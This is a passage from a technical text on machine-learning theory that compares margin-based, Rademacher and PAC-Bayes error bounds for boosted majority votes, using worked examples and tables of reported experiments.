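When the condition holds, Bressan and colleagues assign a cost to each kind of mistake and boost with respect to the total cost. If the costs w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, the lowest expected cost that any coin can guarantee is w₁w₂. For limits of 0.1 on false positives and 0.4 on false negatives, the right costs are 2/3 for a false positive and 1/3 for a false negative. The weak learner's cost is then at most 0.2, compared with 0.222 for the coin. The difference, 0.022, serves as the edge, and the number of rounds grows like ln n divided by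 its square. In each round, the algorithm raises the weights of misclassified examples according to their costs.

The final rule is a majority vote with a shifted threshold. In this example it predicts "positive" when more than a third of the weak hypotheses do. Adding a rule that always outputs +1, with a quarter of the total weight, has the same effect, so the final rule is a weighted vote in the sense used throughout, provided that H contains the constant rule. Its training error is zero on both classes. Bressan and colleagues bound the true error with a compression argument, which counts the training examples needed to reconstruct the vote, rather than with Rademacher complexity. Their theory assumes that x determines the label. When the classes overlap, as in Rigollet and Tong's example, no weak learner can meet such limits on every distribution, and the trade-off between the two errors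 remains.

*Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to weak learners whose error bounds vary with the distribution. Such a learner has a set Z of pairs (z₁, z₂), and on each distribution its two errors are at most z₁ and z₂ for at least one pair in Z. Boosting works exactly when no weighted average (z₁, z₂) of pairs in Z, or of limits of sequences of such pairs, satisfies √z₁ + √z₂ ≥ 1.

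A learner that always meets (0, 1/2) can be boosted, because the square roots add up to 0.71, and so can one that always meets (1/2, 0). But a learner that meets one or the other, depending on the distribution, may be worthless, because the average of the two pairs is (1/4, 1/4), which a coin can reach. Always predicting the more common class, for example, meets one of the two pairs on every distribution. If positives are in the minority, this rule makes no false positives, and its false-negative error is at most one half.

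The boosting algorithm needs costs that depend on Z, which the user may not know. Bressan and colleagues find them by binary search. They start with equal costs and boost until some weak hypothesis fails to beat the coin by the required amount, then use that hypothesis's pair of errors to decide which way to move the costs. The search multiplies the number of rounds by a factor of order ln(1/γ), where γ is the advantage over the coin at the best costs.

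The joint errors z₁ and z₂ don't directly limit L₋ and L₊. If the limit on the joint false-negative error is 0.4, a hypothesis can miss 80% of the positives when half of the examples are positive, and all of them when the share is 40% or less. The 2026 theorem also gives the condition for limits on L₋ and L₊. Suppose that the weak hypothesis has L₋ ≤ b and L₊ ≤ a on every distribution. If a share q of the examples is positive, its joint errors are at most (1 − q)b and qa. The largest value of √((1 − q)b) + √(qa) over all q is √(a + b), so boosting is possible exactly when a + b < 1. For example, a weak learner qualifies if it flags at most 10% of the negatives and misses at most 80% of the positives on every reweighting of the sample.

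## How large the bounds are when computed

To compute the standard bound for a real majority vote, we need the margin loss, which we can calculate from the training data, and the complexity of H. So far we have bounded the complexity by counting the hypotheses and applying Massart's lemma, but we can also measure it.

### Measuring the complexity with random labels

To compute R̃, we give the n training points coin-flip labels and find the weak hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on them. If the hypothesis outputs −1 or +1 and gets a fraction e of the labels wrong, its score is 1 − 2e. R̃ is the average score over k independent sets of labels. For example, if the best hypothesis mislabels 48.4% of the points on average, R̃ is 0.032.

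R̃ is itself a random estimate. Changing one label changes the best score in its own draw by at most 2/n, so it changes R̃ by at most 2/(kn). McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far R̃ can fall below the empirical complexity. If we split δ equally among the three places where the bound can fail, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + \frac{2}{\rho}\Big(\tilde R + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{kn}}\Big) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

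In the running example, the new square root adds 0.19 to the bound with a single draw and 0.019 with 100 draws. With 100 draws, the total excess for 1,000 unrelated hypotheses is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.26 from Massart's lemma. If the 1,000 hypotheses were cut-offs on a single feature, R̃ would be about 0.016 and the excess 0.17.

The estimate is only valid if the search finds the best hypothesis. This is easy for decision stumps, because sorting the examples by each feature and keeping a running sum of the random signs gives the score of every cut-off in one pass. Larger trees are harder to search. If four points sit at the corners of a square, with random signs + on one diagonal and − on the other, a tree with two levels of splits fits them perfectly and scores 1. But no single split does better than chance, so a greedy learner that stops when a split brings no improvement gets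 a score of 0.

A learner that misses the best hypothesis for the random labels makes R̃ too small, and the resulting bound may be false. At a margin of 0.3, a shortfall of 0.01 in the score lowers the bound by 0.067. Imperfect training on the true labels does not make the bound false, because the bound holds for every vote, including a badly trained one. Defining H as the set of trees that the greedy learner can produce does not solve the problem, because the best of those trees for one set of random labels may be one that the learner produces only for other labels. For such classes we need an exhaustive search, a solver that also reports an upper limit on the best score, or a counting argument like Massart's.

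### A held-out test as the yardstick

If a vote is fixed before we look at fresh examples, the bound on its error needs no complexity term. With m fresh examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error by its error on those examples plus √(ln 20/(2m)). For 1,000 fresh positives, the added term is 0.039. The exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound when errors are rare. If the vote misses 50 of the 1,000, its true L₊ is at most about 6.3%, and if it misses none, L₊ is at most 0.3%.

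The per-class bound in the running example also uses 1,000 positives, and its excess is 0.83. We would need about 450,000 positives to get an excess of 0.039 at a margin of 0.3.

### The standard bound on real data

Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj (2022), in *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers*, computed several other bounds for votes on public data sets. They did not compute the Rademacher bound, but we can work out its excess from their set-up. They trained on 80% of each data set and tested on the rest. One of their classes H consists of decision stumps, with six thresholds per feature and label, or 12 stumps per feature. The table applies Massart's lemma to these stumps at a margin of 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The last column is the Hoeffding error bar for the 20% test set.

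| Data set | Training examples | Stumps | Excess of the standard bound | Error bar of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman (survival after surgery) | 245 | 36 | 1.22 | 0.157 |
| Tic-tac-toe (won positions) | 766 | 108 | 0.78 | 0.088 |
| Mushrooms (edible or not) | 6,499 | 264 | 0.29 | 0.030 |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 26,049 | 1,476 | 0.17 | 0.015 |
| CodRNA (non-coding RNA) | 47,628 | 96 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

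The excess is below 1 on four of the five data sets, and the bound adds the margin loss to it. The test set, with a quarter as many examples, gives an error bar about eight to eleven times smaller. On Adult, counting the stumps overstates the complexity because all 123 features are binary. The six thresholds on each feature produce the same split, so there are at most 246 distinct stumps, apart from constant rules. Counting only these lowers the excess from 0.17 to 0.14. Duplicates would not affect the complexity if it were measured with random labels.

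We can't add the tight bound of Larsen and Schalburg to the table, because its constant is unspecified.

### A tightness check with noisy quantum circuits

We can measure the margin loss directly, and we can also use boosting theory to predict how many rounds will bring it below a target. In November 2026, Lukianenko, Patel and colleagues tested that prediction in *Beyond Error Mitigation*. Their weak hypotheses were small quantum circuits with adjustable parameters, simulated on four qubits with noise after every gate. They combined the circuits using two versions of AdaBoost and compared the resources required with those of a standard technique that corrects the noise in a single circuit.

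The Rademacher bound allows a fair comparison of boosted votes and corrected circuits. For the kind of noise studied, every noisy circuit is a weighted average of noiseless ones, so it lies in the convex hull of the noiseless class. Boosted votes and corrected circuits therefore have the same upper limit on their complexity, and two methods with the same margin loss have the same bound on the error.

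Real AdaBoost reached the target margin loss in 110 of 135 runs. An estimate of the required number of rounds comes from the product formula that Mohri and colleagues give for AdaBoost's margin loss, using the smallest measured edge for every round. In the 57 runs where this gave a usable estimate, the median estimate was 120 rounds, while the median number needed was 3.

Lukianenko and colleagues then found where the bound becomes loose by computing each step of the derivation on the trained votes. The median ramp loss was 0.93 times the target, the margin loss that counts whole examples was 1.26 times, the exponential expression that bounds it was 6.3 times, and the final formula in the edges was 6.9 times. The exponential step caused the largest increase in 206 of 221 votes across both versions of AdaBoost. It adds a positive amount even for an example whose margin is above ρ, where the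 margin loss is zero. Because the final formula shrinks so slowly from one round to the next, closing a gap of a factor of seven takes many extra rounds.

This check concerns only the margin loss. The complexity term did not affect the comparison because it was the same for both methods, but it is large here. The circuits can output a constant +1, and boosting may reverse their sign, so the class contains both constant hypotheses, +1 and −1. Its complexity on the 1,536 training examples is therefore at least about 0.020. At the margin of 0.1 that they used, the standard bound adds at least 0.44 to the margin loss, even if we count only these two hypotheses.

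### How PAC-Bayes bounds work

The main rivals of the Rademacher bound are PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The Rademacher bound adds the same complexity term for every vote in conv(H). A PAC-Bayes bound adds a term that depends on how far the learned weights a_h are from prior weights π_h, which we choose before seeing the data. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

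$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{h \in H} a_h \ln\frac{a_h}{\pi_h}.$$

If the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 hypotheses, the divergence is 0 for a plain majority vote among all of them and ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for a vote that uses only one. The divergence for every other vote is between these two values.

The basic theorem concerns the randomised classifier, which uses a single randomly drawn voter for each prediction. Let G be its true error and Ĝ its training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights at once,

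$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat G\,\|\,G) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The bound on G is the largest value that satisfies the inequality, and a computer finds it by bisection. In the running example, if the weak hypotheses get 30% of the training examples wrong on average, G is at most 0.319 for equal weights and 0.326 for the most uneven ones. The theorem itself therefore adds only two or three percentage points to the average training error.

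The step from the randomised classifier to the vote adds most of the looseness. The total weight W of the hypotheses that are wrong on an example has average G, and the vote is wrong when W is at least 1/2. This gives L ≤ 2G, with the same factor of two as in the per-class bounds. In the example, this bound is 0.64.

Other bounds use how often the voters are wrong together. The average of W² is the probability that two voters, drawn independently, both get the same example wrong. If W is at least 1/2 then W² is at least 1/4, so L is at most four times this probability. Masegosa and colleagues proposed this second-order bound in 2020. Lacasse and colleagues introduced the C-bound in 2006, and Germain and colleagues developed it into a learning algorithm in 2015. It uses both the average and the variance of W. The variance depends on how often voters disagree, and with two classes we can estimate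 disagreement without labels. A binomial bound draws, say, 100 voters and doubles the probability that at least half of them are wrong, but it multiplies the divergence by 100.

The four-example vote from the introduction shows how these bounds differ. Its weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and W is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0 on the four examples. Treating these examples as the whole population removes all sampling error:

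| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True error | P(W ≥ 1/2) | 0.25 |
| Binomial, 100 voters | 2 P(at least 50 are wrong) | 0.51 |
| Partition | E[W]/0.6 | 0.58 |
| Factor two | 2 E[W] | 0.70 |
| C-bound | Var(W) / (Var(W) + (1/2 − E[W])²) | 0.80 |
| Second order | 4 E[W²] | 0.84 |

The partition bound comes from Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes*. They start from an exact identity. Let b be the average of W on the examples that the vote gets right, and c its average on those that the vote gets wrong. Then G = cL + b(1 − L), and hence

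$$L = \frac{G - b}{c - b}.$$

Here b is 0.2, c is 0.8 and G is 0.35, which gives the true error of 0.25. In practice we don't know b and c, but we can replace them with lower bounds. Setting b = 0 and c = 1/2 gives the factor-two bound. The weights often allow a larger lower bound for c. With weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, no group of voters has a total weight between 0.5 and 0.6, so W is at least 0.6 whenever the vote is wrong.

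Finding the smallest total weight of at least one half that a group of voters can have is the partition problem, which is hard in general but practical to solve for the votes that Leblanc and Germain study. With many voters of similar weight, some group nearly always has a total close to one half, so the factor is again close to 2. The partition bound is therefore much better than the factor-two bound only when a few voters have most of the weight.

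### Reported values

Leblanc and Germain compared these bounds on 12 data sets. They used decision stumps for the seven two-class problems and forests of 200 trees for the five problems with more classes. They trained each half of a forest on one half of the data and tested it on the other. They trained a separate vote for each bound, usually by minimising that bound. The table gives the bounds in per cent for eight of the data sets, with each vote's test error in brackets. The bound in the VC column is the training error plus a term based on the number of weak hypotheses.

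| Data set | Factor two | Second order | VC dimension | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 75.2 (26.5) | 110.5 (26.1) | 112.0 (28.4) | 37.8 (26.5) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.9 (30.4) | 100.0 (30.2) | 117.0 (32.2) | 69.8 (30.4) |
| Mushrooms | 12.2 (4.8) | 20.6 (0.5) | 59.1 (4.8) | 7.9 (4.8) |
| Adult | 46.9 (22.2) | 52.9 (15.8) | 78.9 (17.2) | 23.2 (21.7) |
| CodRNA | 40.2 (12.0) | 47.4 (11.7) | 38.8 (23.1) | 24.7 (23.6) |
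| Protein (3 classes) | 84.9 (34.9) | 138.3 (36.6) | 73.4 (39.7) | 54.1 (52.0) |
| MNIST (10 digits) | 26.9 (8.0) | 44.7 (4.4) | 37.4 (15.8) | 23.6 (22.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 40.7 (17.1) | 58.6 (13.0) | 40.3 (18.3) | 26.6 (25.4) |

The factor-two and partition bounds stay below 100% on all 12 data sets. The second-order bound is larger than the factor-two bound on each one, even though it uses more information. The partition bound is never larger than any other bound in the comparison, and on eight of the data sets it is within about 2.5 percentage points of the vote's test error.

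The partition guarantee is close to the test error partly because the method chooses a worse vote. On MNIST, its vote has a guarantee of 23.6% and a test error of 22.6%, while the second-order vote has a guarantee of 44.7% and a test error of 4.4%. Choosing the vote with the lower guarantee would therefore give about five times as many errors. Testing the second-order vote on 14,000 fresh images, a fifth of the data set, would give a guarantee of about 5.4%.

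The difference comes from the formulas. G is a weighted average of the voters' errors, so minimising it moves the weight towards the single best voter, and only the divergence term limits this. To improve the partition bound further, Leblanc and Germain set the smallest weights to zero and adjusted the rest to make an even split impossible. Once one voter has more than half of the weight, the vote always agrees with it, so the bound is in effect a bound for one hypothesis. The identical test errors in several rows, such as the three figures of 4.8% on Mushrooms, suggest that different methods settled on the same stump. By contrast, minimising the average of W² favours voters that make different mistakes, which keeps the advantage of voting.

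### A margin bound close to the test error

Biggs and colleagues avoid the factor of two by using margins. Like Schapire and colleagues in 1998, they replace the vote f with a random one, but they draw a whole vector of weights instead of a committee of voters. The vector comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to 1. Its mean is the learned weight vector, and a number K controls how tightly it concentrates there. By a property of this distribution, the total weight that a random vote gives to the correct hypotheses depends only on K and on the total that f gives them. The number of hypotheses does not matter. In terms of the margin y f(x), which is twice the margin in their paper, the random vote differs from f by more than ρ/2 with probability at most

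$$e = \exp\!\big(-(K+1)\rho^2/4\big).$$

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the random vote's margin loss at ρ/2. Replacing the random vote with f, once on the sample and once on fresh data, adds e each time. So with probability at least 1 − δ, L(f) is at most e plus the largest p for which

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_\rho(f) + e\,\|\,p\big) \le \frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},$$

where D is the divergence between the Dirichlet distribution around f and a uniform prior over all weight vectors. We may choose K after seeing the data.

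If half of the 1,000 hypotheses in the running example have 1.5 times the average weight and the other half have 0.5 times, then with K = 1,000, e is below one in a billion and D is 274. A committee drawn by the 1998 method would need 819 members, each contributing ln 1,000, so the corresponding term would be 5,657. The table compares the bounds at a margin of 0.3.

| Bound | Margin loss 0 | Margin loss 0.1 |
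|---|---|---|
| Gao and Zhou, version with kl | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Random committees, as sharpened by Biggs and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Standard Rademacher bound | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Dirichlet bound, for the weights above | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Biggs and colleagues compared their bound with the first two and found those two weak or vacuous in many cases. The Rademacher bound would have been tighter than those two here, but still much larger than Biggs and colleagues' bound.

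D is infinite if any hypothesis has a weight of exactly zero. AdaBoost gives zero weight to every hypothesis it never picks, so its votes need a small weight on each of those hypotheses for the bound to be finite. The Rademacher bound doesn't need this change because it covers both sparse and dense votes.

Biggs and colleagues took the weights from votes trained to minimise other PAC-Bayes bounds, tried 1,000 values of the margin with δ divided among them, and averaged over five runs. Besides stumps, they used forests of 10 trees, training the trees on half of the training data and the weights on the other half. For the forests, in every case they tested across ten data sets and four objectives, their bound was lower than the one that training had minimised. They report that on most of these data sets their bound is very close to the bound from a test set. With stumps on Adult, their bound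 was 0.36 ± 0.10 after they widened the search for K.

The bounds are relatively small for forests of 10 trees. For equal weights and K = 1,000, D is only 17. On Adult, 13,024 examples remain after training the trees, so a margin loss of 0.15 gives a bound of about 0.175. The committee argument gives about 0.40 for the same vote. However, these examples were held out when the trees were trained, so the bound covers only the choice of 10 weights, a much smaller class than all votes over all trees.

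### PAC-Bayes bounds for each class

The basic theorem holds for any distribution, so we can apply it to the positives alone, as with the Rademacher bound. Suppose the weak hypotheses misclassify 10% of the 1,000 training positives on average. With δ/2 for each class, the randomised classifier's error on positives is at most 0.142 for equal weights and 0.159 in the worst case. Doubling these values bounds L₊ by 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.52 from the same calculation with Rademacher complexity. If the average error is 30%, the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.72 to 0.76 and the Rademacher bound is 0.92.

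The Dirichlet bound also applies to the error on a single class. For the uneven weights above, if every training positive has a margin above 0.3, it gives L₊ ≤ 0.25, while the standard bound gives 0.83. D is still 274, but we divide it by 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, so a rare class loosens this bound as much as it loosens the others.

With more than two classes, we may also want to know which classes the classifier confuses. In 2012, Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola proved a PAC-Bayes bound for the randomised classifier's confusion matrix, which lists the error rates for each pair of true and predicted classes. The bound's excess depends on the number of training examples in each class.

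### What a uniform bound still offers

A held-out test usually gives a tighter bound, but its examples cannot also be used to train the vote. In the running example, setting aside 200 of the positives gives an error bar of 0.087. Biggs and colleagues point out that, with a good enough bound, this test data could be used to train stronger voters instead. The scheme Leblanc and Germain used for their forests already uses every example for both training and testing.

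The held-out error bar is also valid only for a single vote fixed in advance. If we compare 1,000 votes on the same 1,000 fresh positives and pick the best, a union bound raises the error bar from 0.039 to 0.070. That is still small, but we must list the 1,000 votes before looking at the test results. If we adjust the weights after each look, the list has no fixed length and the calculation no longer applies.

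A uniform bound covers every vote that we might reach in this way. If H contains the constant rules, the bound also covers later changes of threshold, because shifting the threshold is the same as giving a constant rule some weight. An analyst can therefore trade L₊ against L₋ after training, as often as necessary, and both per-class bounds still hold for the resulting vote.

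## Experiments on margins, class sizes and test error

A bound far above the true error could still be useful if it ranked votes correctly by test error. Suppose two votes use the same H and training sample, but one has larger training margins. The standard bound is smaller for that vote, and we can check whether its test error is smaller too. We can test the per-class bounds in a similar way, since a larger margin on the rare class should lower that class's error when classes differ in size.

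### Test error after the training error reaches zero

Schapire and colleagues ran AdaBoost on the letter benchmark, which has 16,000 training and 4,000 test examples. Each example describes the image of a capital letter by 16 numbers. The weak learner was C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. A single C4.5 tree had a test error of 13.8%. The five-tree vote from the introduction, which made no training mistakes, had a test error of 8.4%, and the vote of 1,000 trees had 3.1%. The larger vote contained more than two million tree nodes, so a bound that grows with the number of voters would lead us to expect it to have a higher test error than the five-tree vote.

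The margins kept changing after the fifth round. With 26 classes, the margin is the vote for the correct label minus the largest vote for any other label. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five trees to zero after 100, and the margin loss at 0.5 fell by about the same amount. The training error stayed at zero while the test error fell, as the standard bound would suggest.

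The bound is still much larger than the test error of 3.1%. With two million nodes in 1,000 trees, each tree has about 2,000 nodes and 1,000 leaves. If such trees can split 16,000 examples into groups of 16 and label each group freely, their Rademacher complexity in a two-class problem is at least 0.196. At a margin of 0.5, the complexity term is then at least 0.79.

Schapire and colleagues also compared AdaBoost with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives every tree one vote. Bagging 1,000 trees on the letter data gave a test error of 6.6%. Up to half of the training examples had a margin of exactly 1, but more examples had margins near zero than with AdaBoost. AdaBoost lowered some of the largest margins and raised the smallest. On a satellite-image benchmark and a vehicle benchmark, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, and AdaBoost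 had the lower test error.

The two methods used the same data and tree program but could grow trees of different sizes. Schapire and colleagues warn that this affects the comparison. Each curve comes from a single run. Adding rounds changes both the margins and the set of trees, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Breiman instead argued that boosting works mainly by reducing variance, the part of the error that comes from the particular training sample. Schapire and colleagues tested this with decision stumps on synthetic two-class data called "ringnorm", using 300 training examples and repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Boosting cut the error from 40.6% to 12.2%, while the variance, by Breiman's definition, rose from 6.7% to 8.0%. They did not check whether the rise was statistically significant, but reduced variance can't explain the 28-point drop in error.

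### Larger minimum margins and a worse test error

If large margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that produces larger ones should do better. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, treated boosting as a game in which one player picks training examples and the other picks a weighted average of weak hypotheses. From this he built an algorithm, now known as arc-gv, that aims for the largest possible minimum margin. It differs from AdaBoost only in the size of the vote it gives each weak hypothesis:

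$$\alpha = \frac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} - \frac12\ln\frac{1+m}{1-m}.$$

The first term is the weight AdaBoost gives a hypothesis with weighted error ε, and m is the smallest training margin of the vote so far. With ε = 0.3 and m = 0.2, α is 0.22 instead of AdaBoost's 0.42.

Let m* be the largest minimum margin that any vote can reach. Under any weighting of the examples, the vote that reaches m* has an average margin of at least m*. For weak hypotheses with outputs −1 and +1, this average margin is a weighted average of 1 − 2ε over the vote's members, so at least one member has 1 − 2ε ≥ m*. Since α is zero exactly when 1 − 2ε equals m and positive when 1 − 2ε is larger, a learner that always finds the best weak hypothesis will find one with a positive α as long as m is below m*.

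Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds with decision trees pruned to a fixed number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had larger margins over the whole distribution, yet its test error was worse on almost every data set. He concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete. The result contradicted no theorem, since an upper bound can be lower for the vote with the higher test error. But it suggested that margins were a poor guide even to which vote would have the lower test error.

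Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*. They needed 500 rounds before arc-gv's margins were clearly larger than AdaBoost's. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, with AdaBoost first in each pair. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path.

| Data (training / test examples) | Test error, % | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
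|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (630 / 69) | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere, radar signals (315 / 36) | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 (1,000 / 5,000) | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 (1,000 / 5,000) | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice sites in DNA (1,000 / 2,175) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

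Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin and the larger test error on all five data sets. Its trees were also deeper, although every tree had 16 leaves. A deep tree puts some examples through a long chain of tests and can single out small groups of them, so Breiman did not fully control for complexity by fixing the number of leaves.

Reyzin and Schapire checked this by measuring each tree's overfitting as the gap between its test and training error. The average gap was larger for arc-gv than for AdaBoost on every data set, for example 9.9 points against 8.9 on ionosphere and 4.7 against 4.3 on splice sites.

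Tree depth explains some rows of the table better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the two depths and the gaps per tree (2.0 and 1.9 points) are nearly equal, yet arc-gv made almost twice as many test mistakes, about 88 compared with 48 in 5,000. The large difference in error on ionosphere amounts to only about one and a half mistakes per split, because each test set had 36 examples.

The standard bound for a finite H doesn't reverse the ranking either. The digit images have 196 pixels with four levels of brightness, so each node has 588 possible tests. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 tests, 16 leaf labels and one of about 9.7 million shapes, so ln|H| is about 123, of which the shapes account for only 16. Even if AdaBoost's trees were limited to a single shape and arc-gv's could have any of them, Massart's lemma would make AdaBoost's complexity only 7% smaller. Arc-gv's minimum margins on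 the digits were 8% larger, so its bound would still be slightly lower. With 1,000 examples, both bounds exceed 1. The evidence for the role of depth is therefore the measured overfitting of the trees, not a computed bound.

### The same complexity for both algorithms

To keep the complexity constant, Reyzin and Schapire switched to decision stumps, which all have the same size and depth. They ran 100 rounds and averaged over 100 trials. AdaBoost again comes first in each pair.

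| Data | Test error, % | Smallest margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29 / 4.15 | −0.06 / −0.01 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58 / 10.27 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10 / 1.12 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28 / 6.38 | −0.07 / −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Splice sites | 6.79 / 7.22 | −0.07 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

With stumps, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all of them. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four. This fits the standard bound, in which a few examples with small margins add little to the margin loss, and the larger margins of most examples allow a larger ρ. The differences in error are small, though. On the digits 1 and 7 the two algorithms differ by one mistake in 5,000, and on breast cancer arc-gv had the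 lower error despite its smaller average margin.

With trees, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost but also deeper trees. With stumps, the complexity was equal, but arc-gv no longer had larger margins overall. Neither experiment compares two votes of equal complexity where one has larger margins throughout. Reyzin and Schapire looked for a weak learner that would allow this comparison and did not find one.

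Another way to hold the weak hypotheses fixed is to keep the ones AdaBoost chose and change only their weights. According to Schapire and colleagues, Breiman, and separately Grove and Schuurmans, used linear programming to find the weights that maximise the minimum margin, and test error rose more often than it fell. In one of Breiman's runs it rose although every training margin had increased. That run is the closest to the missing comparison, but it used the ionosphere data, which has only 351 examples.

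Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a bound that replaces the minimum margin with the Emargin, a margin chosen from the whole distribution of margins. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a larger Emargin and a smaller test error than LP-AdaBoost, the linear-programming version. So there is fairly strong evidence that the minimum margin is a poor guide to test error, but the evidence on the whole distribution is mixed.

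### Gradient boosting

Grønlund and colleagues tested the whole margin distribution by comparing AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used modern gradient-boosting program. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the errors that the current vote still makes, and its trees output real numbers instead of −1 or +1. They ran both methods for 200 rounds with trees of equal size, using half of each data set for training and half for testing. AdaBoost comes first in each pair.

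| Data (training examples) | Test error, % | Mean margin | Mean leaf depth | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover (248,000) | 3.31 / 2.91 | 0.170 / 0.028 | 12.4 / 13.9 | 0.969 / 0.025 |
| Boone, particle physics (33,000) | 5.89 / 5.52 | 0.311 / 0.082 | 10.2 / 10.4 | 0.917 / 0.056 |
| Higgs, particle physics (1,000,000) | 27.7 / 25.1 | 0.075 / 0.018 | 13.5 / 14.7 | 0.990 / 0.029 |
| Diabetes (384) | 26.8 / 26.0 | 0.148 / 0.142 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.973 / 0.214 |

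LightGBM had the lower test error on all four data sets, although its mean margin was about four to six times smaller on the three large ones. On forest cover its margins were smaller across the whole relevant range, and the standard deviation of AdaBoost's test error between runs was only 0.04 points, so the difference of 0.4 points can't be due to chance. Tree depth can't reconcile these results with the margin explanation, because LightGBM's trees were deeper. Its margins also shrank quickly as rounds were added, while its test error did not rise, which is the reverse of what happened with AdaBoost on the letter data.

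LightGBM's margins can be small because of how they are measured. To put the trees' outputs on a scale from −1 to 1, Grønlund and colleagues divided each tree's outputs by the largest absolute value among them. On the forest cover dataset, only about one output in 5,000 was then above 0.95 in absolute value, and most were close to zero. A tree that outputs 0 on an example doesn't change the prediction but still counts toward the total weight, which lowers the margin. If 100 trees have equal weight, and the first gives an example a margin of 1 while the other 99 output 0, the margin falls to 0.01.

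The last column of the table, the moment, is the factor that multiplies 1/ρ² in the refined bound of Grønlund and colleagues. It is the squared distance between the trees' outputs and the vote's score, averaged in a way that emphasises the examples where this distance is largest. On forest cover, with the mean margin as ρ, 1/ρ² is about 37 times larger for LightGBM than for AdaBoost, while the moment is about 39 times smaller. The two differences nearly cancel, which is consistent with the classifiers' similar errors. This comparison leaves out a separate term of order 1/ρ in the refined bound.

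This checks only the ranking. With the constants from the proof, the refined bound for forest cover is many times larger than 1. The two algorithms also differ in more than the size of their trees' outputs, and the moment was chosen after the first experiments had shown what the older bounds missed. Grønlund and colleagues say that the result is not final proof. When they repeated the comparison with stumps, LightGBM again had the lower test error and the smaller moment on all four data sets.

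### How to divide the margin between two classes

All of these experiments report the overall error. For separate classes, the rule of Cao and colleagues divides a fixed total margin β between the two classes, for a classifier that makes no training mistakes. It comes from minimising the sum of the two complexity terms, without the factors they share:

$$\frac{1}{\rho_+\sqrt{n_+}} + \frac{1}{\rho_-\sqrt{n_-}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_+ + \rho_- = \beta.$$

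Put ρ₋ = β − ρ₊ and set the derivative with respect to ρ₊ to zero:

$$\frac{1}{\rho_+^2\sqrt{n_+}} = \frac{1}{\rho_-^2\sqrt{n_-}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-} = \Big(\frac{n_-}{n_+}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Each margin is therefore proportional to its class size to the power −1/4. These margins give a minimum of (n₊^(−1/4) + n₋^(−1/4))²/β, while equal margins give 2(n₊^(−1/2) + n₋^(−1/2))/β. Compared with equal margins, the rule can at most halve the sum of the complexity terms. It lowers the sum by 7% with nine negatives for each positive, and by 21% with a hundred.

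At the fast rate, where the terms are of order 1/(ρ²n), the same calculation gives margins proportional to n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/4), as Cao and colleagues note. With 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, the positives' margin would then be 2.08 times the negatives' instead of 1.73 times.

The best choice of margins also depends on which error we want to bound. The single bound on L by Cortes and colleagues has a complexity that grows with n₊/ρ₊² + n₋/ρ₋². For a fixed β, this sum is smallest when each margin is proportional to its class size to the power +1/3, so the common class gets the larger margin. The table shows the three choices in the running example, with a total margin of 0.6.

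| Margins (positives, negatives) | Complexity term for L | Complexity term for L₊ | Complexity term for L₋ | Average for the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30 (equal) | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.38, 0.22 (power −1/4) | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.19, 0.41 (power +1/3) | 0.21 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

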